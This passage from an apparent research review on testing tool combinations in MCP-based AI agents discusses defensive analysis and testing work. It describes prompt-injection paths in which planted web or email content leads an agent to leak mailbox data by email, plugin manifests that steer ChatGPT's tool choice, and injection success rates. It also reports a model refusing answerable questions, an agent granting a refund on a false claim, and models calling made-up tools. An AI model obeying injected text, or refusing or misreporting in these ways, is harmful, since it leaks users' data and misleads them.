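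*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) suggests marking each ordered pair of tools as allowed, denied or subject to audit. Blocking the email-sending tool after any mailbox search would stop the leak by email, but it would also stop the assistant from replying to anything it had read. A table of pairs can also miss a failure that involves three tools if each pair is acceptable on its own.

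Under another rule, which David C recommends, a model that reads someone's text should have its privileges reduced to that person's. After opening the supplier's page, the agent would lose access to the mailbox and the email-sending tool, and the attack would fail. But reading one stranger's message in the mailbox would also stop the agent from sending email, a serious limitation for an email assistant. Doshi and colleagues propose finer-grained rules that can block some flows, require others, permit harmless ones automatically and refer the rest to the user. For instance, the assistant could send summaries to the user's own address without asking but need approval before replying to a stranger.

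The tracing also produces a list of tests. For each dangerous path, a tester can plant a hostile page or email and check where the data went. Testing three paths 300 times each takes 900 runs. Programs can now do part of this tracing for real tools.

### Whether analysis can replace testing

For a narrow rule, analysis can be better than testing. If ordinary software prevents the email tool from sending to anyone except the user, no web page can get the model to email anyone else through it. A thousand test runs without a leak would only show that leaks through the tool probably happen less than 0.3% of the time.

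Doshi and colleagues checked rules of this kind for their calendar agent with Alloy, a program that searches a logical model of a system for violations by trying every sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found a sequence that sent private data to an outside email. It found no violation when the rules were in place, and the agent could still move a meeting and notify the attendees.

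That result holds only if the analysis starts from an accurate description of what each tool can do, which data is private and which outputs are trustworthy. Doshi and colleagues note that such labels are optional in MCP, and that MCP's guidance is for developers to treat tools as untrusted. A tool's maker could easily label the web reader in the example as read-only, although it can also send data out. The program behind a label can also change, as with OpenAI's approved plugins. Someone therefore still has to run the real tools to check that they match their labels and that the block works.

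Data is also hard to track through the model. Once the agent has read a private message, anything it writes later may paraphrase that message. Acharya and Gupta consider detailed tracking intractable. A cautious developer can treat everything the agent writes after that point as private, but this blocks a lot of useful work. Guessing which text the model used keeps the agent useful but no longer guarantees that private data won't leak.

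Many failures involve no forbidden flow. An agent breaks no privacy rule when it searches the customer records instead of the complaints, or when it accepts a false "refund issued" message. An email with the wrong time would satisfy Doshi and colleagues' rule that every attendee must receive an email after a change. The analysis also can't show how often a model takes a possible path, which a developer needs to know before deciding whether to interrupt every user with a confirmation request.

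Analysis therefore makes run-time testing unnecessary only for specific flows that reliable software blocks. Even then, the developer has to repeat the analysis whenever someone adds a tool or expands what an existing tool can do. Hardy's compiler, for example, was safe until it received one more permission.

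## Surveys of tool catalogues and of developers' testing habits

Developers can trace data between tools only if they know what each tool actually does, and public catalogues now hold far more tools than one developer could read about. Several research groups have examined these tools in bulk, looking for features that could cause problems when an agent combines the tools. Others have read developers' test code or interviewed teams to find out whether they test for such problems. These surveys can show which risky conditions exist and how common they are, but not how often agents fail as a result, because that also depends on which tools people enable together, what they ask for and how the model responds.

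### ChatGPT plugins in 2023

In *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) studied 268 plugins from OpenAI's store as of 6 June 2023. They looked for ways plugins, users and ChatGPT could harm one another through malice or poor design.

The researchers began with a taxonomy, an organised list of possible attacks. They took some from earlier research on websites, phone apps and smart devices, keeping those that a plugin, a user or ChatGPT could carry out. To find new ones, they examined what each of the three could do and how an attacker might exploit it. They sorted the attacks by goal and by who was attacking whom, so attacks by one plugin on another had their own group.

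They then applied the list to real plugins, downloading the manifests and API specifications and reading them by hand to note what each plugin did, what data it collected and whether it needed an account. If a plugin looked capable of an attack on the list, they enabled it in ChatGPT and tried the feature that worried them. They revised the taxonomy when they found a new kind of attack or learned that a listed one wouldn't work. They did not mount any attacks themselves.

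Many of the risks they found involve only one plugin. ChatSSHPlug, for example, asked users for the password or private key to their servers. The counts for attacks between plugins were lower. Twelve plugins could take over requests meant for another plugin, 14 could claim every request on a topic, and two could influence what another plugin received. These counts cover plugins with a risky capability, which some may never have misused.

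The researchers did see several interactions happen:

- Expedia's description told ChatGPT, partly in capitals, to always use Expedia for travel questions. With two other travel plugins enabled, ChatGPT sent travel requests to Expedia without asking the user which one they preferred.
- Two plugins, Tira and Jio, could both shop at the beauty retailer Tira. When a user with both enabled asked for Tira by name, ChatGPT used Jio, which belonged to a different company.
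- AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product descriptions, told ChatGPT to reply only in English. ChatGPT normally answers in the user's language, but with AMZPRO enabled it answered a request in Urdu in English, even though it did not call the plugin.
- A user with Tira and another shopping plugin, Uniket, asked for shoes. ChatGPT showed the same products from both shops, but the Tira links were dead and Tira probably sold no shoes. The model had very likely invented Tira's results, though the researchers couldn't rule out a fault in the plugin.

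The Tira and Jio case best fits the definition of an emergent failure, since the request could not have gone to Jio if the user had only the Tira plugin. AMZPRO's effect is also easy to miss in separate tests, because its server could return perfect product descriptions while the text in its manifest changed the rest of the conversation.

When a request needs two plugins, the first could return altered data for ChatGPT to pass to the second. Iqbal and colleagues judged two plugins capable of influencing another in this way but gave no example of it happening. Plugin companies could also have shared users' data with one another through their own servers, and the researchers could not have seen this from ChatGPT.

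This is good evidence that plugins could interfere with each other in 2023, but each case consists of only one or two recorded conversations, so it gives no failure rate. The researchers also tested only plugins whose manifests already looked suspicious. The 268 plugins made 35,778 pairs, most of which could have interacted badly even if neither manifest looked odd.

Iqbal and colleagues reported the problems to OpenAI before publishing. OpenAI thanked them but said the issues posed no security risk to the platform, and the researchers disagreed. At least one plugin maker had also reported its problem to OpenAI, because only OpenAI could fix it, but it had not. Expedia's description would violate OpenAI's current guidelines.

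### Tool-space interference and the Microsoft survey

The 2023 plugins shared a host, whereas an MCP server presents the same tools to every agent and model that connects to it. Microsoft contrasts this with Magentic-One, whose developers wrote the agents' prompts to make it easy for one agent to hand work to the next. Once someone adds GitHub's MCP server to Magentic-One, the coordinating agent has to choose at every step among three ways to reach GitHub.

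The three routes can give different results for more than the current branch. Permission to use the MCP server doesn't log the browser in, so an agent might read a private project through the server, fail to open it in the browser, and wrongly conclude that somebody has deleted it.

In 2025, Microsoft surveyed servers from two public catalogues, Smithery and Docker MCP Hub, to see how common the conditions for tool-space interference were. It discarded servers that were empty, failed to start or duplicated another, which left 1,470. It then examined these with its program MCP Interviewer, which lists a server's tools and measures features such as how many there are and how complicated their parameters are. GPT-4.1 uses the list to write a test plan that calls every tool at least once, and the program records the outputs and errors. GPT-4.1 can also grade the tools' descriptions and outputs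 against written criteria.

#### Names and numbers of tools

Microsoft found that 775 of the 12,643 tools whose parameters it analysed, about 6%, shared a name with another tool. The most common shared name was `search`, which 32 servers used. Nine servers had a `send_message` tool and eight had `execute_command`, and calling the wrong server's version of either could do more damage than searching in the wrong place.

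If two servers give an agent tools with the same name, the name alone doesn't identify which tool the model is calling. OpenAI's software kit for building agents stops with an error in this case, while Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code adds a distinct prefix to each name. The prefix ensures the call reaches the tool the model named, but the model can still name the wrong one. Microsoft also listed many near-duplicates, such as `websearch`, `web_search` and `search_web`, which a check for identical names would miss.

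A user who picked ten of the 1,470 servers at random would have about a 2% chance of getting two tools called `search`. But people don't pick servers at random, and someone who does a lot of research may well install three search servers. The collision count therefore probably understates the problem for that user. It probably overstates the problem for someone who needs a calendar and a calculator.

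Most servers offered four tools or fewer, but the largest offered 256 and GitHub's offered 91. At the time, OpenAI suggested giving a model fewer than 20 functions at once. Ten servers with four tools each would give it 40, even though each server is reasonable on its own. Controlled experiments are needed to measure how much accuracy a model loses with a larger set.

#### Outputs that crowd out everything else

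Tool outputs take up room in the prompt, and every model limits how much text the prompt can contain. This limit is measured in tokens, which are usually a little shorter than an English word. Half the tools whose output Microsoft measured returned 98 tokens or fewer. One returned an average of 557,766, more than the 400,000 that GPT-5 could hold, and 16 returned more than the 128,000 that GPT-4o could hold.

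An output can cause trouble without exceeding the limit. Suppose a tool returns 100,000 tokens and the agent calls it twice during a task. A model with room for 128,000 tokens can handle the first result but not both, unless the agent's software shortens one. The software might instead drop the user's original instruction or another tool's result, and a later step would then fail for reasons unrelated to the tool in use at that point. MCP sets no limit on output size, so a server's maker can't tell how much room an agent will have left.

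#### Errors that look like results

MCP has a flag for marking a result as an error. Microsoft collected 5,983 results without the flag, and GPT-4.1 classified 3,536 of them (59%) as containing errors. An agent's software can easily retry a call or stop when it receives a flagged error. An unflagged error enters the prompt as an ordinary result, and the model has to detect the error itself. Some of the messages would have been little help. One web search tool returned only "error: job" when it failed, and an academic search tool returned the instruction "retry with 0 or fewer IDs".

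The 59% doesn't measure how often these tools fail in normal use. GPT-4.1 had to invent the inputs for its test calls, and a made-up customer number or a missing login will produce an error from a working tool. GPT-4.1 also judged the results, and Microsoft reports no human check of its judgements. Microsoft also doesn't give the number of errors that servers flagged correctly, so the share of errors that go unflagged is unknown. The finding is still useful to testers because it shows that an oracle that checks only the error flag would miss many failed calls.

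#### What the survey could not reach

Many of the most popular servers need a login, which Microsoft mostly didn't have for its survey. MCP Interviewer could often list the tools on these servers but could do little to test them. Microsoft's figures on output length come from 1,312 tools, about a tenth of the 12,643. Tools that access mailboxes, calendars and company files usually require a login too, so the survey provides less evidence about the tools that handle the most private data.

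The program also tested one server at a time. It found overlapping names, huge outputs and unflagged errors, all of which could cause interference, but it did not measure how often an agent failed when given several servers. Its results could go out of date quickly because a server can change its list of tools at any time, though only 226 of the 1,470 servers declared that they might.

### How large the catalogues have become

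Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, counted 177,436 public MCP tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. These tools form about 15.7 billion possible pairs. Nobody will test every pair, and almost none will ever be used together in the same agent.

Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, collected the tools from GitHub and Smithery and classified them automatically. Some tools read data, some analyse it, and others change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or making a payment. Stein estimated use from download figures, which were available for 3,854 servers with 42,498 tools in total. Over the 16 months, the share of use going to tools that change things rose from 27% to 65%. Much of the growth came from tools that let an agent operate a whole computer or web browser. One such tool can do the work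 of many others, so a tester could learn little about what it might do from a table of permitted pairs.

AI systems now help write many of the tools. Stein found signs of AI help in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. Developers can therefore add tools faster, which makes it harder for reviewers to keep up.

The download figures don't show whether an agent ever called a tool. They also don't show which tools the same person installed together, which a tester would most like to know when choosing pairs to test.

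### Which parts of an agent developers test

Developers of open-source agents publish their test code, so researchers can see exactly what the developers check. In *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) took samples from 39 frameworks (kits for building agents) and 439 applications built with such kits. They classified 759 test functions, which are short programs that run a piece of code and check the result.

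Tests most often targeted tools and closely related code, such as databases and programs that convert data (112 of the 377 framework tests and 149 of the 382 application tests). Only 18 framework tests and 19 application tests targeted the model, and around 1% targeted prompts. By comparison, tests of the model take up 24% to 30% of the effort in ordinary machine-learning projects.

This choice is understandable because a calculator tool should give the same answer every time, which makes a test easy to write and run, while a model may respond acceptably in several ways. But emergent failures can go unnoticed as a result. Hasan and colleagues imagine a home assistant that turns on the lights when a user says it's too dark to read. After the model's supplier updates it without notice, the assistant sometimes responds by asking whether the user would like a lamp on. The lighting tool still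 passes all its tests, and no test would detect the change in the model's choice.

Developers have tools for testing varied responses. DeepEval, for instance, can have a language model judge an answer against written criteria. About 1% of the sampled application tests used it, and none of the framework tests did.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 popular open-source agents. Of these, 137 had conventional tests, 78 had evaluations, benchmarks or similar exercises, and 95 had tests related to security or safety, such as checking that a browser agent can't visit a forbidden site. Only eight had tests for prompt injection or comparable attacks, and tests of failures over several tool calls were rare.

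Some of those evaluations could find emergent failures. Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, has tests that check whether the model chooses the expected sequence of tools, not just whether each tool works. A developer could rerun such tests whenever a new tool is added.

Dai and colleagues also found that 152 of the 157 agents had several ways to do similar things. An agent might be able to change a file through a file tool, a typed command or an MCP server. Of those 152 agents, 142 had approval controls, but a control on one route doesn't necessarily cover the others. If the file tool asks the user before deleting anything and the command line doesn't, a tester who checks only the file tool will wrongly conclude that deletion is safe.

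The study recorded whether tests and controls existed, not whether they worked. The count of eight includes any project with even one weak prompt-injection test and leaves out projects whose developers test privately. The figures are better evidence of what developers pay attention to than of how safe their agents are.

#### How thorough the tests are

Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, measured the quality of the tests in ten large open-source agents. They concentrated on the harness, the software that carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results, and especially on the harness code that depends on the model's output. On average, the agents' tests ran only 44% of the lines in that code. Many agent bugs occur where the model and the harness interact, as *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) also found.

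A test can run a line of code without detecting a mistake in it, so the researchers planted small faults in the code, one at a time, and ran the tests again. A good test that had passed before should then fail. On average, the tests caught 34% of the planted faults, with results for the ten projects ranging from under 4% for RD-Agent to 71% for Kimi Code.

The researchers sampled 700 points where the code branches on something from the model, to see which jobs were undertested. They counted a point as fully tested only if the tests covered every outcome.

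| What the code is deciding | Points sampled | Fully tested |
|---|---|---|
| How to handle a tool action | 165 | 38% |
| What to do with results and other feedback | 87 | 18% |
| How to recover from an error | 51 | 18% |
| How to coordinate the agent's work | 98 | 14% |

Tool actions are tested best, probably because each tool has a fixed list of parameters that a developer can vary one by one. To test error recovery, the developer has to recreate everything that led up to the error. Microsoft's results make this gap more worrying because agents that use public MCP servers are likely to encounter errors that aren't flagged, and the code that handles results and errors is among the least tested.

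The tests also use many stand-ins, which return a prepared response in place of the real model or an outside service. Xiong and colleagues credit Kimi Code's good results largely to a well-organised set of them, including fake models that produce whole sequences of messages. Stand-ins are a sensible way to test the harness because the developer can produce a rare response on demand. But a fake model calls whichever tool the developer specified, so tests with one can't show that the real model would confuse two similar tools or copy a private detail into an email.

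The researchers built a program, HarnessTester, that writes further tests for the neglected code. It found 122 bugs in current versions of the agents, of which 88 were new, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper was submitted. It detected only 43 of 250 past bugs in the projects, but the best existing test generator detected just two.

### How companies check agents in use

Most companies don't publish their test code. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) therefore interviewed 20 teams and surveyed agent developers between April and November 2025. The main survey results cover 86 systems that were already in use or being piloted.

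Of the 31 respondents who answered a question about evaluation methods, 74% relied on people to check outputs, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules (respondents could choose more than one). Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no prepared set of tasks with expected answers (a benchmark). These teams relied on user feedback, monitoring, and live trials comparing two versions of the agent, so they learned about some failures only after release.

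An expert can judge things that a simple rule can't check, such as whether an insurance request makes medical sense. But a reviewer who sees the final output without the trace may miss a fault like the one in the customer-complaint example.

The teams dealt with combinations largely by allowing fewer of them. Sixteen of the 20 teams used workflows whose structure developers had set in advance. In the questionnaire, 68% of respondents said their agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. The fixed structure probably helps more than the step limit. With 20 tools and one call per step, ten unrestricted steps still allow about ten trillion sequences, while a workflow that always looks up a customer's coverage, reviews the request and then lists the risks has only one order to test.

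Security was a lower priority than correct answers. Several teams expected restrictions such as read-only access to keep their agents safe. Read-only access prevents an agent from deleting a database, but it doesn't stop leaks like the one through the mailbox search and the web reader. Such leaks are a concern because 69% of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential data.

The sample is small and not random. The interviews started with the researchers' professional contacts, companies could decline to take part, and most of the teams were in the Americas. Pan and colleagues present the results as evidence of how teams approach the problem, not as estimates for the whole industry. Teams with something to hide were probably less willing to talk, so testing elsewhere may well be worse.

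### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) looked for public information on how developers had tested 30 widely used agents. It found none for 135 of the 240 entries about safety, and developers had published safety evaluations specific to the agent for only four of the 30. An evaluation of the underlying model isn't a substitute, because it may not include the agent's tools. The previous edition, *The AI Agent Index* (2025), covered 67 systems and also found very little about safety evaluations.

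A blank entry doesn't prove that a developer did no testing. Companies may keep results private to protect customers or avoid helping attackers. Either way, customers have to repeat the tests or trust that somebody ran them.

Microsoft recommends that makers of MCP servers publish a short card with each server, listing the models and agents they tested it with, some sample tasks, the usual length of its outputs and any known incompatibilities. The card would take little effort to produce and would show other developers which combinations somebody had already tried.

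## Controlled comparisons of tool sets

The simplest experiment to find interference between tools is to run the same model on the same tasks with and without one of them and compare the success rates. If everything else stays the same, including the instructions and the limits on the length of a run, any difference beyond chance comes from the tool. For example, this comparison would show whether an agent does worse when it has a second tool called `search`, a tool name many servers in Microsoft's survey shared.

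### Adding a tool that nobody needs

In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of giving models one unnecessary tool. They wrote 500 easy questions in ten subjects and asked six models each question with and without a tool that covered the same subject but could not answer the question. For example, when the question was which planet is closest to the Sun, the tool looked up current astronomical data. The models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without the tool and 63.5% with it.

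Many of these failures happened without a tool call. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of runs. It could identify an anemometer, an instrument that measures wind speed, when it had no tool, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. It seems to have treated the tool's purpose as a limit on what it could answer. A test that checked only whether the model avoided calling an irrelevant tool would have given it about 92%.

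Two of the six models lost almost nothing, and all six date from 2025 or earlier, so the average is weak evidence about current models. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope recovered up to 45.6 points, but it also made some models less likely to use the tool when a task required it.

Removing a tool makes for a less clean experiment, because a capable agent may find a substitute. *AutoformBench* (2026) tests whether agents can translate advanced mathematics into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. When the researchers removed the tool for building a project, GPT-5.6 Sol ran the build through another tool on 26 of 72 problems. Similarly, removing the email tool from an agent that also has a command line may not stop it from sending email.

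### Measuring the interaction between two tools

To test two tools, A and B, a developer needs four versions of the agent: one with both tools, one with each tool alone and one with neither. If S is the success rate, tool A adds S(A) − S(neither) on its own and S(A,B) − S(B) when B is already there. The interaction is the second amount minus the first:

S(A,B) − S(A) − S(B) + S(neither)

If the interaction between tools A and B is zero, A improves the score by the same amount with or without B. Suppose an agent answers 40% of questions about customers correctly with neither search tool, 60% with the customer-record search, 65% with the ticket search and 70% with both. The interaction is 70 − 60 − 65 + 40 = −15 points. The agent still does best with both tools, so the negative interaction doesn't mean that they interfere. Two tools that help with some of the same questions will usually have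 a negative interaction. If the agent scored only 55% with both, the interaction would be −30 points and the agent would do worse than with either tool alone, which would be a good reason to read the traces.

The formula also works for the rate of a particular harm. If an agent can leak mail only when it has both a mailbox search and an email sender, the other three terms are zero and the interaction equals the leak rate with both tools.

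The interaction is noisier than any one of the four measured rates it combines. With 100 independent runs per version and success rates near 50%, the standard error is 5 points for each rate and 10 points for the interaction, so an interaction of −15 points could easily be chance. Using the same tasks in all four versions reduces this noise, because differences in task difficulty then largely cancel out.

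### When a correct tool leads the agent astray

*Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared whole sets of tools for finding the cause of a software fault. Its 375 cases came from three online systems, each made up of many small services. In each case, the agent had to name the faulty service and the type of fault, such as a memory shortage or a network delay.

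The researchers built tools at three levels. Six data tools return raw measurements, twelve analysis tools look for anomalies and relationships in them, and six diagnosis tools suggest likely causes. The model Qwen3.7-Plus worked through the cases with every combination of levels.

| Tools available | Correct service ranked first | Correct type of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 52.7% | 24.3% |
| Analysis | 68.8% | 44.4% |
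| Diagnosis | 82.8% | 45.6% |
| Data and analysis | 64.0% | 47.3% |
| Data and diagnosis | 83.6% | 47.6% |
| Analysis and diagnosis | 78.2% | 48.6% |
| All three | 78.0% | 49.0% |

Adding the analysis tools to the data tools raised accuracy in finding the service by 11.3 points, from 52.7% to 64.0%. Adding them to the diagnosis tools lowered it by 4.6 points, and adding them to the data and diagnosis tools together lowered it by 5.6 points, from 83.6% to 78.0%. With the data tools always present, the interaction between the analysis and diagnosis tools is −5.6 − 11.3 = −16.9 points. Overlap between the tools can't fully explain this, because the agent did better with only the data and diagnosis tools than with all three sets.

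The traces show that adding the analysis tools lowered accuracy by changing how the agent acted on the diagnosis tools' top suspect. In 99.9% of the matched runs that produced a top suspect, the diagnosis tools named the same one with or without the analysis tools, and the top suspect was correct in more than 80% of runs. With the analysis tools added, the share of runs in which the agent abandoned a correct suspect rose from 4.2% to 9.3%, while the share in which it corrected a wrong one rose only from 2.7% to 3.8%.

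In one case, the fault was a delay in the login service. A diagnosis tool ranked that service first, but an analysis tool ranked a memory reading from the payment service as the top anomaly. The agent found no unusual memory or processor use in the login service, decided that its slowness was a side effect, and blamed the payment service. The payment reading may well have been the most unusual, but it wasn't the cause. This is an emergent failure, since each tool's output was reasonable and the agent went wrong in weighing them.

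The result also depended on the system. When the agent replaced the diagnosis tool's suspect with the analysis tool's, it was right 79% of the time in one online shop but only 5% in the other two systems. Adding analysis to diagnosis raised accuracy from 81.1% to 88.0% in that shop and lowered it from 90.1% to 80.5% in another of similar size. A developer who tested only the first shop would have kept the analysis tools, as would one who scored only whether the agent identified the type of fault, because the tools improved that in every system.

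A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, scored 13.9 points lower when the researchers added the diagnosis tools to the other two levels, though it used them in only 0.8% of runs. Its runs became longer and contained more malformed calls. As in Paturi and colleagues' experiment, merely making tools available hurt performance.

All the models came from the Qwen family, and the researchers created the faults deliberately. Each comparison also added at least six tools at once, so the success rates can't show which tool was responsible.

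### Whether more tools always hurt

*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) starts from the common view that agents get worse as their tool lists grow, and reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time from short lists of varying length, but 87.1% from a fixed list of five. In *ComplexMCP* (2026), success rates fell for several of four models, among them GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, as irrelevant tools were added. Small models lose accuracy early, and in *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B fell from 67.7% accuracy with 15 tools to 50.8% with 120.

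Stronger models can handle far longer tool lists. *GATEWAYBENCH* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven MCP gateways, which are programs that connect an agent to many MCP servers at once. Four put every tool definition in the prompt. The other three give the agent a few tools for finding the rest, so it loads definitions on demand. The tests used 150 ordinary tasks in travel, finance and customer management, and added up to 1,500 irrelevant tools from real servers. The table gives average success rates with OpenAI's standard agent software.

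| Model and delivery method | No added tools | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, full list | 75.3% | 75.0% | 72.0% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.1, on demand | 47.5% | 41.1% | 42.9% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5.4, full list | 87.2% | 87.2% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4, on demand | 85.1% | 86.0% | 85.8% | 85.6% |

With the full list, GPT-5.4 lost almost nothing up to 1,000 added tools and about four points at 1,500. On-demand loading removed that loss. GPT-5.1 handled on-demand loading badly because it often skipped the search and called tools it had made up.

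In a smaller experiment with GPT-5.1 and tasks on real MCP servers, Zheng and colleagues increased the pool of irrelevant tools from 158 to 358. The success rate barely changed with two of the three gateways, from 52.3% to 54.0% with a full list and from 44.7% to 43.7% with on-demand loading. With the third, which also loaded tools on demand, it fell from 34.7% to 23.3%. The researchers ran each condition only once and gave the drop little weight. They were right to be careful, because one gateway's score with GPT-5.4 in the main experiment fluctuated as the pool grew, from 89.3% to 84.0%, back to 89.3%, and then to 78.0%.

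A bigger limitation is that the experiment does not test interference between tools with similar functions. The added tools were dummies that only returned errors, and Zheng and colleagues removed any related to the task because calling one would have caused an artificial failure. They therefore measured how well agents cope with a crowded prompt. An agent with three working search tools also has to choose among them, which could be difficult even in a list of ten tools.

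#### How much of the loss comes from the model

*ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) added tools similar to the right ones, though the instructions explained how to tell them apart. When the visible list grew from 8 tools to 128, success fell by an average of 12.3 points across 21 combinations of model and settings. Success did not fall for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, but both solved nearly all the tasks with either list, so harder tasks might still reveal a loss.

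Much of the average loss came from a limit of 1,024 tokens per response, which for many models included their reasoning. With 128 tools, some models reached the limit before calling any. For the six configurations that hit it most often, raising the limit sixteenfold cut the average loss from 43.7 points to 2.7. Across the whole study, the automatic grader labelled 849 failures as tool-selection errors, but the agent called no tool in any of those runs. A developer who trusted the labels would have rewritten tool descriptions instead of raising the token limit.

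#### Where losses begin

These experiments suggest that irrelevant tools do not clearly hurt a capable model's performance until the list reaches somewhere between 1,000 and 1,500 tools, provided the model is given the full list and has enough room to respond. That estimate comes from tests of GPT-5.4, which is older than OpenAI's GPT-6 models, and Xu and colleagues tested no more than 128 visible tools. Even so, OpenAI's 2025 suggestion to use fewer than 20 functions at once looks very cautious as a general rule for current models.

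Cost and prompt space become a problem sooner. In Zheng and colleagues' test, loading the full list with 1,500 added tools used an average of about 233,000 tokens per turn, compared with 12,600 when tools were loaded on demand. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) reports that PayPal's tool definitions would fill 70.1% of a 200,000-token prompt before the user had typed anything. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), the coding agents Claude Code and Codex now load some tools on demand. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that loading tools on demand raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 79.5% to 88.1% in internal tests with large tool libraries.

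On-demand loading adds the risk that the search may miss the right tool. In Xu and colleagues' tests with a catalogue of 2,048 tools, a simple word-matching search found all the tools an agent needed only 19.4% of the time, compared with 77.8% for a search that first chose a service and then looked among its tools. Selecting tools in advance can have the same drawback. In *TaReD* (2026), an agent that saw short descriptions of all 457 tools did slightly better than one limited to a preselected subset.

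A third method, code mode, has the agent write a short program that calls several tools and returns only the final result. Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, found that code mode raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 85.7% to 99.2% with 42 tools and used 84% fewer tokens. Two other models needed a description of what each tool returns. Without it, their success rates in code mode fell by 22.7 and 39.5 points.

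How tools are delivered to the agent also affects security. With GPT-5.4 and no added tools, attacks hidden in tools or their results succeeded 47.2% of the time in Zheng and colleagues' full-list gateways and 30.9% in the on-demand ones. Most of the difference came from malicious tools, which were less likely to reach the agent when it loaded only what it needed.

### Deciding whether a run succeeded

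All these comparisons depend on the oracle. Paturi and colleagues had a language model read each answer, which is reasonable for questions with one correct answer but riskier when the agent is supposed to change something, as in the to-do list example.

Tau-bench is a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to look up and change records in a database. The scorer compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced.

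*AT-AT* (Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a later version of the benchmark. A customer says they booked a flight ten hours ago and demands a full refund under a 24-hour rule. The booking is actually about 13 days old. In one run, the agent accepted the customer's account, told them they were within the 24 hours, and cancelled the reservation. Anyone who reads the conversation without checking the dates would miss the mistake, but it is detectable in the database, which contains a cancellation that should not be there.

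A state check also misses some failures. It would pass the wrong answer in the customer-complaint example, since no record changed, and it would miss private mail leaked through a web address. Xu and colleagues check that the answer is exact and cites the right records, that the agent made the required change, and that nothing else changed.

#### Succeeding every time

An average success rate can hide how unreliable an agent is. Tau-bench therefore also uses pass^k, the chance that all k runs of the same task succeed. If each run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, pass^k equals p^k. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has about a 43% chance (0.9^8) of succeeding in all of eight runs.

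To score a set of tasks, the tester calculates pass^k for each task and averages the results. This average depends on how failures are distributed across the tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of trials overall. If the first has a 90% success rate on every task, its pass^8 is 43%. If the second always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, its pass^8 is 90%. The second agent is easier to deploy because its developer can find the failing tasks and block them.

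A tester with more than k runs can estimate pass^k as the share of possible sets of k runs that contain no failure. With 27 successes in 30 runs, the estimate for k = 8 is 38%.

The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works. It is close to useless for an agent that issues refunds, because a correct refund in one run doesn't undo wrong refunds in seven others.

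Repeated runs also show how much of a difference is noise. When Xu and colleagues repeated some of their tests, the outcomes disagreed in 12.1% of conditions. If one task in ten starts failing when a tool is added, the tool may therefore not be the cause.

### Repairing tools from traces

Once a comparison has exposed a problem, the traces can help the developer fix it. Ravichandran and colleagues at Netflix automated this with a program called AT-AT. It gives a coding agent the traces of earlier runs, their scores and the tools' source code. The coding agent looks for repeated mistakes and edits the tools' descriptions and, if allowed, their code. The researchers then run the original agent, unchanged, on tasks the coding agent has not seen.

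In the refund case, AT-AT changed the booking lookup to also return the hours since booking and whether the 24-hour rule applied. The agent then refused the refund. In a telephone-support case, the customer lookup returned three phone lines without saying which one the caller was using. The agent checked the first, found plenty of data left and made the wrong diagnosis. AT-AT added a tool that finds the line directly from the phone number.

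The researchers ran each unseen task 30 times with the old tools and 30 times with the new ones, using GPT-4.1 as the agent.

| Type of task | Original tools | Descriptions and code edited | Descriptions only edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 52.2% | 59.2% | 51.3% |
| Retail | 77.0% | 74.7% | 74.1% |
| Telephone support | 29.5% | 36.8% | 31.2% |

Only the rise from 29.5% to 36.8% was statistically significant. Editing descriptions alone gave no significant gain anywhere and nearly tripled the cost of a telephone-support run. The comparison is imperfect because the description-only version also received the traces in a less convenient form, but a better description couldn't have supplied the missing phone-line lookup. DRAFT, an older method that rewrites descriptions, lowered success in telephone support from 29.5% to 25.6%, a statistically significant drop.

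Another optimiser, GEPA, provided an accidental control in the Retail tests. It returned the tools unchanged, and they still scored 0.9 points lower than before. When the researchers repeated the experiment with five different models as the agent, AT-AT produced no significant improvement in any of the three areas. The telephone-support gain may therefore depend on the agent, which would be a problem for a shared tool whose maker doesn't know which models will call it.

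Netflix also tested edited descriptions on three of its own MCP servers, using tasks from recent employee requests. Tool calls fell by roughly a quarter to a third on each server. Completed tasks rose from six to eight out of eleven on one server and didn't change on the other two. These samples are too small to show that the agents became more reliable, but they suggest that clearer descriptions can reduce wasted calls.

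### What a fixed set of tasks misses

A fixed set of tasks makes comparisons fair, but the number of tasks can overstate how varied they are. Rai's main test had 119 tasks built from only 21 templates. Six of the 12 planned comparisons were statistically significant when Rai treated the tasks as independent. Two of those six were no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the shared templates. Adding another hundred tasks from the same templates would do little to show how the agent handles a new kind of request.

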